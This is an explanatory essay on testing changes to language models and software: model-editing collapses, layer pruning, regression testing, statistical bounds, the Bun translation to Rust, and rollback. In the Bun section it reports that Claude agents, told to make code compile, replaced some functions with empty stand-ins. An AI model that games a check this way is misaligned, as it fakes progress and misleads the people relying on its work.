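One edit can make a model useless. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) applied ROME to facts one at a time and counted a collapse whenever perplexity exceeded 1,000. It counted 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. The worst edit to Llama-2-7B raised perplexity to 7,751, while a randomly chosen stable edit left it at 37.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced these failures to the denominator in ROME's formula. If the formula uses the same key throughout, the denominator $k^\top C^{-1}k$ is always positive, but the software mixed keys computed with and without preceding text. When the subject is the first token of the prompt, these two keys are very different and their product can be close to zero. Dividing by it produces a very large change to the matrix. The paper prevented the collapses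 by using only keys with preceding text, and by adding a random opening to prompts that begin with the subject when querying the edited model.

The problem is easy to reproduce. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used ROME to place China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first and only token of the subject. Perplexity rose 50-fold, and both the denominator and the size of the change were three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges. Checking both before saving an edit takes almost no time and would catch this kind of failure.

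### How thousands of edits add up

Edits that are harmless individually can also break a model as they accumulate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they applied the edits in sequence, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000, with sharp falls in edit success and general language ability. When they calculated the changes for all the edits together, the model still worked after 10,000.

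The difference comes from how changes to the weights build up. Liu and colleagues proved upper limits on the size of the weights after $t$ edits. The limit grows in proportion to $t$ if a method ignores earlier edits, but only with the logarithm of $t$ if it takes earlier keys into account, as AlphaEdit does. For a joint calculation, the limit doesn't grow with $t$. These are worst-case limits, so the weights may drift less in practice.

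They also found a way to get the result of the joint calculation from edits that arrive one at a time. If old and new facts count equally, the update for edit $j+1$ is

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v_{j+1} - W_j k_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

where $A_{j+1}$ is $K_0K_0^\top$ plus a term $kk^\top$ for every edit so far. The bracket contains only the error that remains after the earlier edits, and $A$ records which directions those edits used. In exact arithmetic the result is identical to that of the joint calculation, but rounding errors can accumulate.

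Other recent tests found different limits for AlphaEdit. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its published success at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

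| Study | Method and model | Edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | MMLU 60.5% (62.75% before) |
| Anand | AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | MMLU 27.5% |
| Anand | MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 1,000 | MMLU 24.25% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | New answer preferred for 99% of edits |
| Suresh and Hariharan | AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | New answer preferred for 49% |
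| Suresh and Hariharan | AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | New answer preferred for 69% |

In Anand's tests, edit success stayed at 100% even when MMLU accuracy fell to chance, so an engineer who checked only the edited facts would have missed the damage. Anand estimated the preserved knowledge from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection.

The partial recovery at 10,000 edits is strange. All four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested scored 48–49% after 5,000 edits, about what guessing between two answers would give, and GPT-J then returned to 98%. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or an evaluation error. The general decline in Llama-3-8B is more believable because it appeared on several other tests. Its MMLU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it became worse at deciding which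 requests to refuse.

AlphaEdit also hardly worked on two newer models. After 2,000 edits, the new answer was preferred for only 49% of edits in Phi-3 and 45% in Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in the models' designs are the cause. Phi-3 merges matrices that AlphaEdit treats as separate, and Gemma-2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit is designed for changes that reach the stream unaltered.

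Some damage doesn't show up even on general tests. In one of Anand's experiments, 1,000 edits made with LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged, but the model became worse at judging which documents to believe about unedited facts. In the quarter of these judgments where it was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Perplexity had roughly tripled, so there was some warning. MEMIT did similar harm by changing five layers, but applying the change to any one of these layers alone had almost no effect.

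The damage also depends on which directions the weights move. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits gradually distort the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, which the model needs for its general abilities. Filtering out the parts of an update that interfere with these patterns preserved those abilities much better.

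Published success rates for the edits themselves are also often too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested single edits by asking ordinary questions and letting the model write its own answers. The success rate was 38.5%, compared with more than 96% in earlier work. The main cause of the difference was that earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens when scoring each token of its answer, which also revealed how long the answer should be. A model could therefore pass even if, on its own, it would have got the first word wrong or contradicted the new answer after giving it.

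### Removing memorised text by its curvature

Some edits are meant to remove a whole kind of behaviour, such as reciting passages from the training data. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) did this without first locating the passages. It split weight matrices into components and ranked them by curvature, the same quantity that Optimal Brain Damage uses to estimate the harm from deleting a weight. A memorised passage depends sharply on a few directions of its own, which hardly affect other text. Those directions therefore have low curvature when averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts share have high average curvature.

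The method keeps the components with high average curvature and deletes the rest. It suppressed recitation more effectively than a recent unlearning method, including recitation of passages not listed for removal, and it raised perplexity less.

The edited models became consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but they could still reason logically and answer questions about facts given in the prompt. The paper suggests that arithmetic and factual recall also rely on specialised directions that few texts use, even when the model has not memorised the particular sum or question. An average curvature score would rate the deleted components as the safest to remove, so an engineer who prunes by such a score should test arithmetic and factual recall separately.

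## Checking the system after the change

The same change can look harmless or disastrous depending on which tests the engineer runs afterwards. Experiments on language models show this, because several research groups removed whole layers in similar ways and then tested different abilities.

### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They looked for blocks that hardly change the direction of the residual stream. For a block of $n$ layers starting at layer $\ell$, they measured

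$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$ at the last token of a text. The distance is 0 if the block leaves the direction unchanged and 0.5 if it turns it by a right angle. They removed the block with the smallest average distance, which was usually deep in the network, and repaired some of the damage with a short round of fine-tuning on web text.

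Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed nearly flat until researchers had removed 45–55% of the layers from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B and about 20% from the Qwen models. It then fell abruptly to chance level. But Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as soon as the researchers removed any layers. An engineer who ran only MMLU might have called about 40% of that model's layers dispensable.

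Later studies used harder tests. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and set it problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve. One set was AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems. Averaged over three ways of choosing the layers, the model solved 44.8% of them without one layer and 14.8% without two. (The researchers write in their introduction that accuracy collapses after a single layer, but their detailed results for this model put the break at two.)

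In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried harder to repair the damage from pruning. They removed 25% of the layers from four models, then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers that each model had generated before pruning.

| | Gromov and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
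| Layers removed | Up to most of them | One to three | 25% |
| Repair | Fine-tuning on web text | Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions | Fine-tuning on the intact model's answers |
| Tests that suggest little harm | MMLU, flat until 20–55% of layers are gone | MMLU, which declines gradually | Multiple choice, about 90% of accuracy kept (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Tests that suggest serious harm | GSM8K and HellaSwag, which fall with any removal | AIME 2024, 14.8% solved without two layers | Tasks with written answers, 63.4% of accuracy kept (same model) |

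One explanation is that small errors build up in long answers. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes 300 steps without a mistake 74% of the time. At 99% per step, that falls to 5%, although a test of single steps would barely show the drop from 99.9% to 99%.

But output length can't be the whole explanation. When Gromov and colleagues made a pruned model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer, its accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of cuts. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layers damaged arithmetic itself, even on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which need only one token of output. Average accuracy on these sums fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered only to 51.1% after fine-tuning.

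*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) suggests why other tests may show little effect. The layers in the second half of a model depend very little on each other, so removing one barely changes what most of the others compute. The paper also found that nearly all layers seem to matter for the token the model is currently predicting, so the later layers' independence doesn't make them dispensable.

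Fine-tuning can also remove a symptom of damage without restoring the lost ability. After Wang and colleagues used one method to remove two layers from Qwen3-8B, every answer they checked repeated a long string of text at least ten times. Fine-tuning stopped the repetition, but the model still solved far fewer hard problems than the original. In one example from another model, the pruned version endlessly repeated a statement about the number 17. The fine-tuned version gave an orderly argument that would have passed a check for repetitive text, but its answer was 5 and the right answer was 110.

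Even training directly on the test task didn't restore the accuracy lost to pruning. Shrestha and colleagues trained all the remaining weights of three pruned models on GSM8K problems, then tested them on new ones. Llama reached 51.5% (79.3% before pruning), Qwen 65.2% (89.4%) and Mistral 11.3% (46.1%). The researchers don't claim that recovery is impossible, and much longer training might do better. They also examined a published model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. It still scored only about half as well on GSM8K as the original, although its developers report better results after further stages of training.

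### What to test

Before making a change, the engineer should run the tests on the old system and save the results. Any test of the intended effect should fail on the old system, because a test that passes both before and after can't show that the change worked. The table gives examples for an edit that updates a model with the name of a company's new chief executive, and for a change that raises the online shop's maximum delivery fee from €20 to €25.

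| What to check | Edited model | Changed code |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | It names the new chief executive | A 30 kg parcel costs €25 |
| Close variants | It gives the same answer in other words and languages, and still names other companies' chief executives correctly | A 10 kg parcel still costs €20, and an 11 kg parcel now costs €22 |
| Unrelated abilities | Arithmetic, programming, long reasoning | Refunds, invoices, speed |
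| Rare inputs | Very long prompts, prompts that begin with the company's name | A weight of zero, a full disk |
| Safety | It refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that resemble them | Customers can't open each other's orders |

Close variants show whether a change is too narrow or too broad. A model may give the new name for one wording of the question and the old name for another, or it may start naming the same person as the head of every company. The rare inputs should cover the method's known weak points, such as the prompts beginning with the subject that caused single ROME edits to destroy a model.

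The tests of unrelated abilities should include the work people will use the system for. Shrestha and colleagues warn that a heavily pruned model can look almost intact on standard multiple-choice tests while it "silently degrades" on reasoning tasks. The choice of test data can also affect which parts an engineer removes. Wang and colleagues found that one pruning method ranked layers 20 and 17 of Qwen3-8B as the most dispensable with books as the test data, but layers 2 and 3 with competition mathematics.

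Safety needs its own tests because developers add much of a model's safe behaviour late in training, and ordinary compression or fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken it, even when the new training data is entirely harmless. General ability scores can stay the same while the model becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests, so people who work on preserving safe behaviour measure it separately before and after a change. They also check whether the model refuses harmless requests. Including examples of the desired behaviour in the repair training can help preserve it, but the engineer still has to test the result.

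Fine-tuning a model to repair one problem changes it again, so the engineer should repeat all the tests on the final version. In software, engineers can use a dependency graph to choose which tests to run first, and Bun's test runner has a filter for changed files. A full run is still necessary before release because the graph may be missing some dependencies.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a changed system passes every one of $n$ trials. If it fails on a share $p$ of all inputs and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is only 5%:

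$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A perfect score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% on similar problems. If one of the $n$ trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$. If the engineer then fixes the fault, the count must restart with new trials, since the earlier ones tested a different system.

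The bound is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred prompts made by changing the names in ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten prompts. The engineer also can't use the same trials to build the system and to judge it. If someone keeps repairing a program until it passes 300 tests, passing them is little evidence of how often it will fail on other inputs. The bound also covers only failures that the test can detect. If the test checks only the answer, a program that returns the right answer but leaks memory counts as a success.

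A valid bound can become out of date when usage changes. Suppose 1% of a model's prompts are in French, so a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. If all 300 succeed, the bound on the failure rate for prompts in general is 1%, but the bound for French prompts, based on only three successes, is 63%. If half the prompts are later in French, nearly a third of all answers could be wrong. The engineer can avoid this by testing important groups of users or inputs separately, with 300 trials for each group that needs a bound of 1%.

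### Replacing nearly all of Bun

Programmers rely on regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Such tests can justify even large changes, such as the 2026 translation of Bun from Zig into Rust, which replaced most of the program. Bun's developers could use the same tests on both versions because they had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs.

Claude agents repaired failures until the new version passed the whole test suite on six platforms. On Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he checked by hand that the tests were running. This was a sensible precaution because, when told earlier to make the code compile, the agents had replaced some functions with empty stand-ins.

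The suite still missed some faults. By July, Bun's developers had fixed all 19 known regressions from the translation, four of which Sumner describes.

| What went wrong | Cause | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pages failed to reload properly during development | Rust removes debugging checks from release builds, and one of these checks contained a necessary step | Only in release builds |
| Bun crashed while reading text | The Rust code rejected a leftover byte that the Zig code had ignored | Only for certain text with an odd number of bytes |
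| Bun crashed on large projects | A placeholder value lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272 | Only in very large projects |
| An update menu misspelled package names | Code that adds colour to the text also altered the names | Only when the menu displayed names as links |

Each fault appeared only with a particular setting, size or input. Planting similar faults in the new code, as in mutation testing, could have shown in advance which kinds the test suite would miss. The developers also began testing Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, with automatically generated inputs. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 fixes, which suggests that the remaining faults in well-tested code can be very rare.

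More regressions appeared after the public release of version 1.4.0, the first version written in Rust. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), the notes for the next release, lists at least seven. In one, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early. The notes don't attribute these regressions to the translation. Bun's announcement of version 1.4 also lists more than 2,900 other fixes and many new features, any of which could have caused them.

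Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version had fixed by July. The new version was probably better overall, but this doesn't help a user whose program depended on something that broke. Dutta and colleagues' compressed models had the same problem, because the answers that improved hid the ones that got worse.

### Comparing versions and releasing gradually

A regression test requires someone to specify the correct result. An engineer can avoid this by giving the same inputs to the old and new versions and comparing their outputs. Real traffic is especially useful because it includes uses that nobody thought to test. A service can send a copy of each request to the new version while users continue to receive the old version's answers. Processing the copy must not have side effects, or an online shop, for example, would charge its customers twice.

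Some differences between the old and new versions' outputs are meaningless, such as a changed timestamp or random variation in a language model's wording. Running the old version twice on the same requests shows how many of these to expect. The engineer still has to judge which version is right when they differ, and copied traffic can't show how users would have responded to the new answers.

Prisma, a company that hosts applications on Bun, reports a before-and-after comparison in which a script repeatedly read the same stored file into memory. On the old release, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions. On a test build of the Rust version, it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions. Prisma also found that the new version could reconnect to a database after the system had paused an application, whereas the old one could get stuck permanently. It launched a public beta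 of its hosting service on the Rust version, but says only that these particular failures went away.

In a gradual release, engineers give the change to a small share of users first and watch for trouble before adding more. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a new fault affects one in 10,000. Releasing the change to 1% of traffic should produce about one failure a day. The chance of seeing none is 37% on the first day but only 5% over three days. This is the $3/n$ rule again, with $n$ equal to 30,000 requests. An engineer who expands the release after one day without failures would often miss the fault. Memory leaks may take even longer to detect, because they do harm only after a program has been running for some time.

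Bun's developers offered the Rust version to volunteers before its public release. Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, began using the Rust version in its programming tool Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code when the latest public version was 1.3.14. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the switch. This is encouraging evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but it doesn't cover the rest of Bun or any faults that users didn't notice.

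If the new version fails, the engineer can roll back to the old one. This requires keeping a working copy of the old program or the original weights. The rollback may still fail if the new version has changed stored data in a way that the old one can't read. A trial rollback before the release can reveal this problem.

### How reversibility changes the decision

An engineer needs less evidence for a change that is easy to undo. Let $B$ be the benefit if the change works, $L$ the loss if it turns out to be harmful, and $q$ the probability that it is harmful. On average, the change is worth making if

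$$(1-q)\,B > q\,L \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose a change would save €1,000 if it worked. If a gradual release and a quick rollback would limit the loss from a failure to €1,000, the engineer can accept any probability of harm below 50%. If the change can't be undone and a failure would cost €99,000, the probability must be below 1%. Test results that justify a small trial may therefore be far too weak to justify deleting the only copy of a database.

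When the translated Bun code passed the tests, Sumner was confident enough to merge it into the main codebase, but not to release it. Developers can reverse a merge through version control, but a faulty release can disrupt users' work before anyone withdraws it.

Being able to roll back limits the damage only if somebody notices it soon enough. A crash is obvious, but a model that has become slightly more willing to help with dangerous requests may attract no complaints. Restoring the old weights won't undo what people have already done with its answers. Changes that could cause this kind of damage need stronger evidence beforehand, even if replacing the model would take only minutes. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the downloaded copies.

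Making a change reversible often takes less work than gathering enough evidence for an irreversible one. A programmer can disable a function for a month before deleting it. An engineer who edits a network with LoRA can store the additions in a separate file and leave the original matrices unchanged, so that removing the file undoes the edit.
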